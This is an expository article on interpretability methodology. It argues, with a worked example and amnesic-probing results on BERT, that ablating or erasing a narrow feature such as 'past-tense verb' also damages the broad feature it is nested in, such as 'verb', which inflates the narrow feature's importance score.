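# Does ablation measure a feature's importance or its entanglement with other features? Broad and narrow features in neural networks

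## How removing a feature became a measure of its importance

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of what a neural network computes, while it runs, to see what changes. Researchers use it to judge how much a network relies on some property of its input. They remove the property, measure how far performance falls, and treat the size of the fall as the property's importance. This works only if the ablation removes the intended property and little else. That condition can fail when one property is a special case of another, as "past-tense verb" is of "verb", because removing the special case can also damage the general one.

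### Representations, features and directions

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. It takes in text or an image as numbers, each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces an answer, such as a guess at the next word. The list of numbers, or vector, that a layer computes for an input is called a representation of that input. In a language model, each word has its own representation at every layer, usually a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

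A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is cheerful. A single number in the representation's vector rarely stands for one feature, such as "verb" or "past tense". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated properties. Researchers therefore look for directions. If the numbers in a vector are the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions, a direction is a fixed pattern of change across all the coordinates, with some increasing and others decreasing. When a network encodes "verb" along a direction, the representations of verbs lie further along it than those of nouns.

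The assumption behind this practice has a name, the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a compact form. A representation $h$ is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

On this picture the representation of "sang" contains a vector for "verb", a vector for "past tense", something to do with music, and much else. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found features that no straight direction describes well. Most of the methods for removing a feature lean on it anyway. (Usage varies. Many papers, the survey among them, call the property a "concept" and keep "feature" for the geometric structure that carries it.)

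### What a probe can and cannot show

To find out whether a representation encodes a feature, researchers train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the feature from representations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes as a way to study what individual layers do. To probe for "verb", a researcher collects the representations of a few thousand words, labels each word as a verb or not, and fits one weight for every number in the vector. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts "verb" if the total is high enough. If it does well on words outside its training set, the information is present in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. The weights also define a direction, which researchers can use to remove the feature.

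A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a small network that adds three whole numbers. Its middle layer has three units: unit A holds the sum of the first two inputs, unit B holds the sum of all three, and unit C holds the last input. The output copies unit B and ignores the others. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two inputs from unit A and the last input from unit C without error, but changing the values of A and C would not change the output.

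The same mistake is possible in large networks. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can carry leftover information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also succeed by detecting a correlate of its target. For example, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may partly be detecting frequency.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the gap using the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A probe tests for association, whether A goes with B. A claim that the network uses the information is about intervention, whether changing A would change B, and evidence of association is not enough to support it. Neuroscientists have long had the same difficulty, because they can often decode more from a brain region than the animal's behaviour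 depends on. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw this parallel and recommend selectively removing or changing the information, then checking whether later computation changes as expected.

### Ablation and the importance score

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents ablation as the counterpart of these lesion studies.

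In computing, engineers who wanted smaller networks adopted the idea. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) describes how Mozer and Smolensky, in 1989, estimated how much a network's error would change without a given unit and deleted the units that mattered least, a method they called skeletonization. The same estimates can be used to rank units by importance. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) states the usual rule that if removing a unit greatly reduces performance, that unit is by itself very important to the task. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies the rule to one category of input at a time, so a group of units can matter a great deal for some categories and hardly at all for others.

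The resulting number is the importance score:

$$\text{importance score} = \text{performance before ablation} - \text{performance after ablation}$$

Suppose a language model fills in 60 of 100 missing words correctly, and 45 after an ablation. The score is the difference, 15 points. Barez and colleagues define the same difference for a single input and then average it over many inputs. They also define a version that divides the difference by the original performance to give the share lost, here a quarter. Some studies replace accuracy with the change in the probabilities the model assigns to every possible word, because an ablation can shift those a good deal without altering the top guess.

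To ablate a unit, the experimenter only has to choose what to replace its value with. Geiger and colleagues list the common choices: zero, the unit's average over many inputs, random noise, or its value on some other input. Ablating a feature such as "verb" is harder because no single unit holds it, so the experimenter must first decide which part of the vector carries it. The usual choice is the probe's direction. The experimenter measures how far each representation extends along that direction and subtracts that amount, so that verbs and nouns no longer differ along it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports that researchers routinely treat a large drop as evidence that the computation depends on what the probe found, and a drop near zero as evidence that it does not.

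A single direction may not hold everything a network encodes about a feature. Concept erasure is a more thorough kind of ablation that edits the representations so that nobody can predict the chosen feature from them. The reasoning stays the same. As *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) explains, if a network uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the network worse at the task, so a property whose removal makes little difference contributes little to the network's strategy. The paper applies this test to grammatical properties in a language model.

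Even a perfect ablation can reveal whether a network uses a feature but not how, as Geiger and colleagues observe. Hu and colleagues stress that the change after an intervention also reflects how the rest of the network responds. A backup route can hide the loss of something the network normally relies on, which makes importance scores too low, whereas the problem with narrow features mostly makes them too high.

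Elazar and colleagues ask every ablation to be complete, meaning that it fully changes its target, and selective, meaning that it changes everything else as little as possible. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) attributes a similar standard to earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues, that a good intervention alters one intended factor and leaves the rest as intact as possible. Any change to other features is collateral damage, and how much of it an experimenter can avoid depends on how the target relates to its neighbours.

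### Independent, correlated and nested features

Studies of features have tended to overlook this question. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that researchers usually evaluate features one at a time, tacitly assuming that each is independent of the others. To test this assumption, they generate sentences with four labels each (voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter) and control how often particular labels occur together.

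Two features are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. If past-tense sentences in a collection are cheerful exactly as often as present-tense ones, tense and sentiment are independent in that collection. Removing tense then need not disturb sentiment, although it still could if the network stores the two in overlapping directions.

Correlated features tend to occur together, but either can occur alone. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its grammatical role. English sentences rarely start with a verb, so a probe for "verb" can use information about position, and an ablation based on the probe may also remove some of that information. Experimenters can reduce this problem by also fitting the probe on sentences that break the pattern, such as commands. Mueller and colleagues note that two features that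 always occur together can't be separated without further assumptions, but even a couple of exceptions make separation possible in theory.

A broad feature is a general property, and a narrow feature is a more specific one tied to it. The pair is nested when the narrow feature can be present only if the broad one is, as with "past-tense verb" and "verb". "Sang" has both features, "sings" is a verb but not in the past tense, and "song" has neither. No word is a past-tense verb without being a verb, so the narrow feature never appears by itself in a network's inputs or in the examples used to train a probe on it. However, many verbs are not in the past tense, so comparing "sang" with "sings" varies the tense while keeping "verb" constant.

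The categories that people look for in networks are often nested. Dogs are animals, for example, and Paris is a city. *Amnesic Probing* uses a coarse set of 12 grammatical labels and a fine set of 45, and fine labels like these serve mainly to subdivide coarse ones.

### The problem with the score for a narrow feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a language model relies on "past-tense verb" when it predicts words. She trains a probe to tell past-tense verbs from all other words, then edits the representations until no such probe can succeed. Most of those other words are not verbs, so "sang" differs from "song", "table" and "of" partly in its tense and partly in being a verb. Removing the whole difference must therefore remove some information about both.

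The model now predicts worse, and the researcher records a score of 15 points. Some of that drop comes from the loss of tense. Some may come from the model becoming less sure that the word was a verb, which affects its predictions for nearly everything that can follow in the sentence. The score combines the two losses, but she wanted only the narrow feature's own contribution, the part of the score that remains when the broad feature is held fixed. That part could be 14 points or 2, and she can't tell which from the score alone.

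This matters because people usually read importance scores as claims that a model relies on tense, a patient's diagnosis or a customer's postcode. Joshi and colleagues hold that an ablation supports a weaker claim, that this particular edit changed the model's behaviour under the test conditions. Concluding that the model relies on the feature assumes that the edit affected only that feature, and this assumption is weakest for nested features. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that erasure can leave some of its target behind or affect other concepts, and that either failure confounds the causal claim.

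Comparisons between features also become less reliable. Two narrow features whose own contributions are identical can receive very different scores if one belongs to a broad feature that the model relies on constantly and the other to one it hardly uses. Elazar and colleagues declined to rank their grammatical properties by importance, because erasing different properties had removed different amounts of the representation.

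The stakes are higher when the feature is dangerous. Suppose a developer erases "question about nerve agents" from a model, and the model can no longer answer such questions. The model may have lost only that narrow subject, or a good part of chemistry. A score computed only on questions about nerve agents would look the same in both cases, so the developer would learn little about where the dangerous knowledge lies.

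Researchers have responded in four ways. Some still delete the feature, but change the representation as little as possible and run controls to find out what else was removed. Others use counterfactual replacement, which changes the feature's value, for example from past to present, so that the word remains a verb. A more direct approach is to work out what the narrow feature adds to the broad one, roughly the difference between past-tense verbs and other verbs, and remove only that. Others train a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few learned directions, and ablate one of its learned units, called latents, hoping that training has already separated "past tense" from "verb".

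## A worked example: why erasing a narrow feature damages a broad one

The artificial model below is small enough that we can calculate the damage by hand. It has a broad feature and a narrow one nested inside it, and its task depends only on the broad feature. The narrow feature's true importance is therefore zero, so any score above zero is an error of the method.

### Two features and three kinds of word

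Let $B$ stand for the broad feature "verb" and $N$ for the narrow feature "past-tense verb". Each equals 1 when a word has the feature and 0 when it does not. The representation of a word is

$$x = B\,u + N\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1. Half of all words are verbs, half of the verbs are in the past tense, and no other word ever is. That leaves three kinds of word.

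| Example | $B$ | $N$ | Share of all words | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| song | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | $0$ |
| sings | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | $u$ |
| sang | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | $u + v$ |

The task is to tell verbs from other words. The model measures how far $x$ extends along $u$ (call this the broad score) and answers "verb" when the score is above 0.5. Verbs score 1 and other words score 0, so the model is always right. It doesn't use $v$, so changing "sang" to "sings" doesn't change its answer, which is what it means for $N$'s own contribution to be zero.

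The example's geometry is simple, but similar geometry has been found in trained models. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that trained vision and language models hold for general categories and their special cases, such as "mammal" and "dog". The cosine between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, averaged about 0.72. The difference between them was nearly at right angles to the general vector. In the example, the cosine between $u + v$ and $u$ is 0.71, and their difference, $v$, is at right angles to $u$.

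### What separates past-tense verbs from other words

An experimenter who wants to erase $N$ needs to know how words with $N = 1$ differ from words with $N = 0$. The average past-tense verb is $u + v$. Among the remaining words there are two like "song" for every one like "sings", so their average is $\tfrac{1}{3}u$. The difference of the class means is

$$(u + v) - \tfrac{1}{3}u = \tfrac{2}{3}u + v$$

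This difference contains a good deal of the broad direction. The $\tfrac{2}{3}$ is the fraction of comparison words that are not verbs. This fraction grows as the broad feature gets rarer. If only one word in ten were a verb, with half of the verbs still in the past tense, the fraction would be about 0.95.

Deleting only $v$ would leave the representation $B\,u$, which still shows whether a word is a verb, and that is evidence about $N$. With no information about a word, the probability that it is a past-tense verb is one in four. It is one in two for a verb and zero for any other word. Knowing whether a word is a verb therefore cuts the average log loss, a standard penalty for putting probability on the wrong answer, from 0.81 bits to 0.5. Some researchers would accept this remaining information and remove only $v$, but that does not meet the standard for concept erasure.

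### Linear guardedness

That standard comes from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022). Representations are guarded against a feature, for a given family of classifiers, when no classifier in the family predicts the feature better than one that ignores the representation and always guesses from the overall frequencies. For linear guardedness, the family is all linear classifiers, so in the example no linear classifier can do better than giving every word a one in four chance of being a past-tense verb.

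*LEACE* (2023), named after its erasure method (least-squares concept erasure), proves that representations are linearly guarded against a feature exactly when all the classes have the same mean, which makes linear guarding easy to check. The proof covers every convex loss, including log loss. Under a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss of the average prediction. For a linear classifier, that average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. So the classifier can do no better than if every word sat at the mean of its class, and if the means coincide, it can't tell the classes apart. Conversely, if the means differ, tilting the classifier slightly along the difference lowers the log loss.

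A linear eraser multiplies each representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. By the same rule, it guards a yes-or-no feature exactly when the matrix sends the difference of the class means to zero. For $N$, that difference is $\tfrac{2}{3}u + v$. An eraser could leave $u$ unchanged, but its matrix would then have to send $v$ to $-\tfrac{2}{3}u$ to make the sum zero. This would lower the broad score of "sang" even though $u$ itself is unchanged.

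A feature can be guarded, meaning that no linear classifier can predict it, and still be present. Ravfogel and colleagues construct an example with one cluster of points in each quadrant of a plane. No linear classifier can predict the feature from these points, but a four-way classifier that identifies the quadrant reveals it completely. This matters for language models, whose output is a choice among thousands of words.

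### The forced average

If a linear eraser guards $N$, then by the rule, the past-tense verbs have the same mean after the edit as the other words, and therefore the same mean as all words. The past-tense verbs in the example all share one representation, so the edit maps them to a single point, which is their mean. Every past-tense verb is therefore mapped to the mean of all words.

Careful erasure uses the constant that keeps the overall average unchanged. *LEACE* proves that this constant also changes the representations least. Half of the words in this example are verbs, so the average broad score is 0.5. Erasure therefore lowers every past-tense verb's broad score from 1 to 0.5, the model's threshold.

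The eraser can keep the other verbs above the threshold and the non-verbs below it, so three quarters of the answers stay right. For the past-tense verbs the model has nothing to go on, and the slightest noise decides the answer. Half of these coin flips come out right:

$$75\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 25\% = 87.5\%$$

Accuracy has fallen from 100% to 87.5%, so the importance score of $N$ is 12.5 points. With this fixed threshold, no linear eraser that guards $N$ and preserves the average can achieve higher accuracy. An eraser that changes the average can lower accuracy further by putting every past-tense verb on the wrong side of the threshold.

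A cleverer eraser does not avoid this problem. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes an eraser that removes one feature while exactly preserving the covariance between the representations and a label the user wants to protect. If the user protects "verb", the verbs still average 1 and the non-verbs 0, but "sang" still scores 0.5, because that result depends only on the equality of the means. The eraser keeps the verbs' average at 1 by raising "sings" to 1.5.

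The result also doesn't depend on $u$ and $v$ being at right angles. In a real network, past-tense verbs differ from one another in many other ways, so they wouldn't all end up at one point. Their broad scores would scatter around the overall average, and if the scatter were symmetric, about half would still fall on the wrong side.

### When the narrow labels determine the broad one

Part of the broad feature survived in the example because $N$ does not determine $B$. A word with $N = 0$ may or may not be a verb, so the eraser could keep "song" and "sings" apart.

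That freedom disappears when the experimenter erases a complete set of narrow labels. Suppose every word carries one fine label, such as "past-tense verb", "present-tense verb" or "plural noun", and each fine label belongs to one coarse label. The mean of a coarse class is a weighted average of the means of its fine classes. If erasure has made every fine mean equal to the same vector $\mu$, then

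$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{verb}] = \sum_{z} P(z \mid \text{verb})\; \mathbb{E}[x \mid z] = \sum_{z} P(z \mid \text{verb})\; \mu = \mu$$

where $z$ runs over the fine labels that count as verbs. The same holds for nouns and every other coarse class. All the coarse means are equal, so by the rule from *LEACE* no linear classifier can predict the coarse label either. Full erasure of the fine labels erases the coarse label.

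The same result holds for nonlinear erasure. If the edited representation is statistically independent of the fine label, it is also independent of anything the fine label determines, including the coarse label. Elazar and colleagues erase 45 fine grammatical labels. If the erasure fully succeeded, it would also remove the 12 coarse labels, to the extent that the fine labels subdivide the coarse ones.

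Erasing a broad feature need not damage a narrow one. After "verb" is erased, verbs and non-verbs have the same average representation, but "sang" and "sings" can still lie on opposite sides of that average, and a linear classifier can still separate them.

### Correlation is enough

Nesting makes the conflict severe, but correlation alone is enough to cause it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for pairs of yes-or-no features where all four combinations occur, so neither feature is nested in the other.

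Suppose someone erases $N$ and hopes to leave the score for $B$ untouched, meaning that its average depends on $B$ and on nothing else. Let $\beta$ be the difference in how common $B$ is between the two groups:

$$\beta = P(B = 1 \mid N = 1) - P(B = 1 \mid N = 0)$$

An untouched score then has different averages in the two groups because the groups contain different shares of $B$. The gap between these averages is $\beta$ times the gap between the score for $B = 1$ and the score for $B = 0$. Linear guardedness requires the group averages to be equal. If $\beta$ is not zero, erasure must either destroy the score's ability to separate $B$ or shift the score in one group relative to the other. In the nested example, $\beta$ is $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$, which is also the coefficient of $u$ found earlier.

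Suppose half the sentences in a collection are in the past tense, and 60% of those are cheerful, compared with 40% of the rest. A model scores cheerful sentences 1 and gloomy ones 0, so the average score is 0.6 for past-tense sentences and 0.4 for the others. To remove tense, an eraser could subtract 0.1 from the score of every past-tense sentence and add 0.1 to every other score, making both averages 0.5. A threshold at 0.5 would still classify every sentence correctly, so accuracy would show no damage even though every cheerfulness score had changed.

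Erasing a feature does reduce accuracy when the correlation is stronger. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest radiographs, where the task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the erased feature was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the images with a tube, 88% also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. This is close to nesting, with a $\beta$ of about 0.77. Performance drops most on the images that follow the correlation. The model has to rank images with both a pneumothorax and a tube above images with neither, and the shift moves these two groups towards each other, as it did with "sang" and "song".

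The paper gives a formula for this loss under simplifying assumptions, including bell-shaped scores with equal spread in every group. By this formula, a model that correctly ranks 95% of pairs when tube status is the same in both images would, after erasure with a $\beta$ of 0.77, correctly rank only about 65% of the pairs that follow the correlation. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes and four vision models, the predicted losses tracked those that He and colleagues measured.

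Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give a two-dimensional example in which removing gender damages a profession classifier that never used gender. For image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that when two concepts are entangled, no method can perfectly erase one and perfectly preserve the other. It also derives a minimum amount of damage to the second concept, which rises as the first is erased more completely. The results of thirteen existing methods are consistent with this bound.

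### Limits of the example

The example assumes that the network encodes both features as directions, that the experimenter edits one layer, and that the model's readout, the rule that turns the broad score into an answer, stays fixed. Each assumption affects what the 12.5 points mean.

The fixed readout matters most. Any linear eraser that removes only $\tfrac{2}{3}u + v$ leaves "sang" a third of the way from "song" to "sings". The verbs have moved relative to the old threshold, but a new threshold between "song" and "sang" would restore 100% accuracy. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that retraining a linear readout without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) gives identical predictions for all erasers that remove the same directions. The choice between such erasers can still matter when the retraining uses regularisation or the readout stays fixed. In interpretability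 research, the readout has to stay fixed because the question is what the existing model does.

Complete, nonlinear erasure would leave less of the broad feature for a new readout to recover. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if predictions are statistically independent of membership in one of two groups, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in how common the predicted label is in each group. In the example, all past-tense verbs are verbs and a third of the other words are, so the two error rates must sum to at least $\tfrac{2}{3}$. The total number of errors is lowest when they all fall on the smaller group, the past-tense verbs. Even then, $\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3}$, or a sixth, of all answers are wrong, so no readout could exceed 83.3% accuracy.

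*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) bounds the same loss in terms of information. After perfect erasure, a representation can retain at most the uncertainty that was left in it once the erased feature was known, which in the example is 0.69 bits out of 1.5. It can therefore reveal at most 0.69 bits about being a verb, compared with 1 bit before the erasure. Simulations in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) show the same pattern. The more strongly a feature depended on the erased one, the less well the paper's method recovered it, while features independent of the erased one stayed almost perfectly recoverable.

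The assumption that features are straight directions is harder to assess. If a network encodes tense in a curved way, the difference of means captures only part of that encoding, and a linear eraser will leave the rest for later layers to use. The forced average still holds for the mean broad score, but a network that uses its features nonlinearly may not respond to that score as the example's threshold does.

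Editing only one layer can reduce the measured damage, because a later layer might use the rest of the sentence to identify "sang" as a verb and restore the score. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction at all 80 layers of a language model because later layers can write it back after an edit at one layer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls this kind of compensation self-repair. In a deep network, the score for $N$ could therefore be below 12.5 points, even though the edit moved every past-tense verb to the average at the edited layer.

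## The case for ablation: erase, then run controls

Those who hold that ablation measures a model's use of a feature reply that collateral damage would matter less if an experimenter could measure it. They propose erasing the feature thoroughly, then running controls to find out how much of the fall in performance has other causes. Elazar and colleagues developed the best-known version of this approach, amnesic probing, and applied it to BERT, an early language model from Google.

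Ablation can test whether a network uses a feature, which a probe can't do. It can also remove features that editing the input can't. Nobody can rewrite a sentence so that its words have no part of speech, but arithmetic can remove part of speech from a vector. Ablation also leaves the original network unchanged, whereas some other ways of making a network forget a feature retrain it, so the experimenter ends up studying a different network.

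### Iterative nullspace projection

The eraser in amnesic probing is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It repeats the probe-based deletion described earlier in rounds. For a yes-or-no feature, each round trains a linear probe, scales its direction $w$ to length 1, and edits every representation $x$ as follows:

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

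Take $w = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x = (2,\ 1)$. The probe's total is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the edit subtracts $2w = (1.2,\ 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, whose total is zero. The edit makes the total zero for every word, so this probe can no longer distinguish between them. The vectors whose total is zero make up the probe's null space, hence the name.

One round is rarely enough, because other directions usually predict the feature too, though less well. The experimenter trains a new probe on the edited representations and projects again, repeating until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues stopped once a probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of that baseline. When a feature has many labels, the probe has a set of weights for each, so each round removes about as many directions as there are labels.

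Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender associations from word vectors and then tested whether a linear classifier could still sort words into male-leaning and female-leaning. After they removed ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", the classifier was right 80.7% of the time. Ten rounds of INLP brought that down to 54.4%, close to chance. But even after 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network was right 85% of the time, so INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find.

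INLP's stopping rule uses probe accuracy, which is a looser test than linear guardedness as defined earlier, and with nested features the outcome can depend on small details. In the worked example, a probe that leaves the widest possible gap between past-tense verbs and other words finds exactly $v$, the tense direction. Once $v$ is removed, a new probe can do no better than call every verb past-tense, which is right for 75% of words. Never answering "past-tense" is just as accurate, so INLP stops, "verb" remains, and tense gets its correct score of zero. If 60% of verbs were in the past tense, however, calling every verb past-tense would be right for 80% of words, against 70% for never doing so. INLP would run a second round and delete $u$ as well. Every word's broad score would then be zero, the model would answer "not a verb" every time, and the importance score of tense would rise from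 0 to 50 points.

*Null It Out* describes a refinement that would help here. To erase gender from a classifier of professions, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on members of a single profession, such as nurses, so that it could not use differences between professions. Training tense probes only on verbs would find $v$ and no further directions, whatever the share of past-tense verbs. Amnesic probing uses the version without this refinement, which trains each probe on all words together.

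### Six properties erased from BERT

BERT's last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for each word, and a final step uses that vector to predict the word. Elazar and colleagues erased one property at a time from the vector and left the final step unchanged. In their first experiment the words were unmasked, meaning that BERT's input included the word it had to predict. This makes the task close to copying, and BERT gets about 94% of words right.

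They erased dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object), fine and coarse part-of-speech tags, named-entity labels (such as person or organisation), and two markers for whether a word starts or ends a phrase. Before erasure, word-prediction accuracy was 94.12% on the data for dependency labels and part-of-speech tags, and 94.00% on the data for the other properties.

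| Erased property | Labels | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after removing random directions | Word prediction with true labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 41 | 738 | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 45 | 585 | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 12 | 264 | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
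| Named entities | 19 | 133 | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Phrase start | 2 | 36 | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase end | 2 | 22 | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

The phrase boundaries best show why the method is useful. Probes detected them with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the same answer. Yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction. Someone who relied on probes alone would have concluded, probably wrongly, that BERT's final step uses phrase boundaries. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with importance.

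The null result applies only to the layer that was edited. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information about phrase boundaries. They had BERT predict hidden words from context and erased information about phrase endings at each layer in turn. Performance fell most when they erased it at layer 6 of 12.

The hidden-word version also shows which errors erasure causes, and these are perhaps the strongest evidence that it removes the intended information. After coarse part-of-speech tags were erased, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences. In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it. Its accuracy on determiners fell from 82% to 17%, but was 84% when the same number of random directions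 were erased instead. We would expect these mistakes from a model that has lost information about which part of speech a sentence needs.

### Removing as many random directions

Deleting hundreds of directions from a 768-dimensional vector will hurt a model whatever those directions encode, so the first control measures this general damage. Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of directions as INLP had, but chose them at random. They counted a property as used only if erasing it did more harm than the random removal.

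The result is clear for coarse tags, where random removal lowered the score by about 4 points and erasure lowered it by 32. For fine tags, erasure lowered the score by 82 points, but random removal lowered it by 38, so the amount of information removed doesn't explain the other 44. That gap is uncertain too, because random removal did more harm than INLP when Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*.

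For dependency labels, INLP removed 738 directions and left 30. Random removal lowered accuracy to 12.31%, and erasing the labels left it only 5 points lower. Random directions would therefore have produced nearly all of the 87-point importance score. With hidden words, erasure removed the entire vector, and accuracy was 4.67% under both erasure and random removal.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found the same problem with a different kind of ablation. They studied GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, whose 144 attention heads carry information from one word to another. For each of five linguistic properties, they removed the 96 heads that mattered most for identifying it. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by between 3.62 and 4.22, compared with 3.52 when they removed 96 random heads.

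The control is worth running because it catches cases like these, but it controls only for how much an ablation removes. A random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is almost never close to the direction for "verb", so random removal leaves "verb" nearly untouched, while erasing "past-tense verb" may remove much of it. If erasure does more harm than random removal, the erased directions carried something the model uses, but that could be either tense or the broad feature it belongs to.

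### Giving the labels back

The second control is meant to test whether the erased directions carried anything besides the tag. Elazar and colleagues attached 32 extra numbers to each erased vector, with a distinct pattern for each label, so that the vector again contained the word's true tag. They then retrained the word-prediction step to use these numbers and kept the rest of BERT frozen. If the erasure removed only the tag, putting it back should repair the damage, and any damage that remains must come from other information the erasure removed.

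Coarse tags pass the control, with accuracy rising from 61.92% to 97.26%. That is higher than the original 94.12%, which shows that the original is the wrong baseline. When Elazar and colleagues added labels and retrained without erasing anything, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original, to around 97% or 98%. Compared with that result, fine tags are about 5 points short at 92.68%, and dependency labels are more than 20 points short at 73.78%.

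Elazar and colleagues accept that erasing dependency labels must also have removed some unrelated features, partly because INLP removed so many directions. They also concede that a full recovery would not prove that INLP had erased only the label, because the retrained step might use the restored label to make up for other losses. This limitation is the main problem when features are nested.

### Why nested features pass both controls

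Restoring a fine tag, such as "past-tense verb", also restores the coarse tag, "verb". So accuracy will recover whether the model had needed the tense or only the fact that the word was a verb.

The worked example, whose model does not use tense, shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the model's representations have 768 numbers, as BERT's do, and an experimenter erases a full set of fine labels: "past-tense verb", "other verb" and "not a verb". INLP needs both $u$ and $v$ to distinguish the three labels, so it deletes both in the first round. Every broad score becomes zero, the model outputs "not a verb" every time, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

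The erasure passes both controls. Removing an equal number of random directions barely changes the broad scores, so accuracy stays at 100%. When the true fine labels are attached, a retrained readout learns that two of the three labels mean "verb", and accuracy returns to 100%. An experimenter could reasonably report that distinctions as fine as tense add 50 points to this model's accuracy, when the part of them that goes beyond "verb" adds nothing.

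The BERT results have the same ambiguity. Erasing the fine tags lowered accuracy by 82 points, and some of that drop presumably comes from losing the coarse tags. Subtracting the 32-point drop from erasing the coarse tags alone won't isolate the rest, because erasing the fine tags removed more than twice as many directions and so did far more general damage. Accuracy also can't fall below zero, so once a model gets most words wrong, further damage can't lower its accuracy much.

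### Restoring only the broad label

A small change to the second control would separate the two. After erasing the fine tags, the experimenter restores only the coarse tags, retrains the word-prediction step, and counts what stays lost. A separate run restores the fine tags as before, and the difference between the runs estimates the narrow features' own contribution:

$$\text{own contribution} \approx \text{accuracy with fine tags restored} - \text{accuracy with only coarse tags restored}$$

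Both runs start from the same erased vectors and include the same retraining, so damage to unrelated features lowers both scores and should largely cancel when we subtract one from the other. In the worked example, restoring just "verb" or "not a verb" brings accuracy back to 100%, so the difference is correctly zero. For BERT, the run with fine tags reached 92.68%. If the run with coarse tags reached 90%, distinctions such as tense would account for less than 3 points of an 82-point score, but if it reached only 40%, they would account for more than 50.

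The control could still overestimate how much the original model used a tag, because it measures what a retrained step can do with that tag. Restoring phrase-start labels raised accuracy from 94.21% to 96.96%, although erasing them had not lowered BERT's accuracy. The gain may come from the retraining itself, or from the step learning to use the labels, but either way, it does not show what BERT relied on before. The restored tags are also always correct, whereas a probe could read the fine tags from BERT's vectors only 89.5% of the time. Even so, the estimate would no longer attribute the coarse tags' effect to the fine tags.

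No one seems to have published a run of this control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored labels after erasing both fine and coarse tags, but each time they restored the complete set they had erased.

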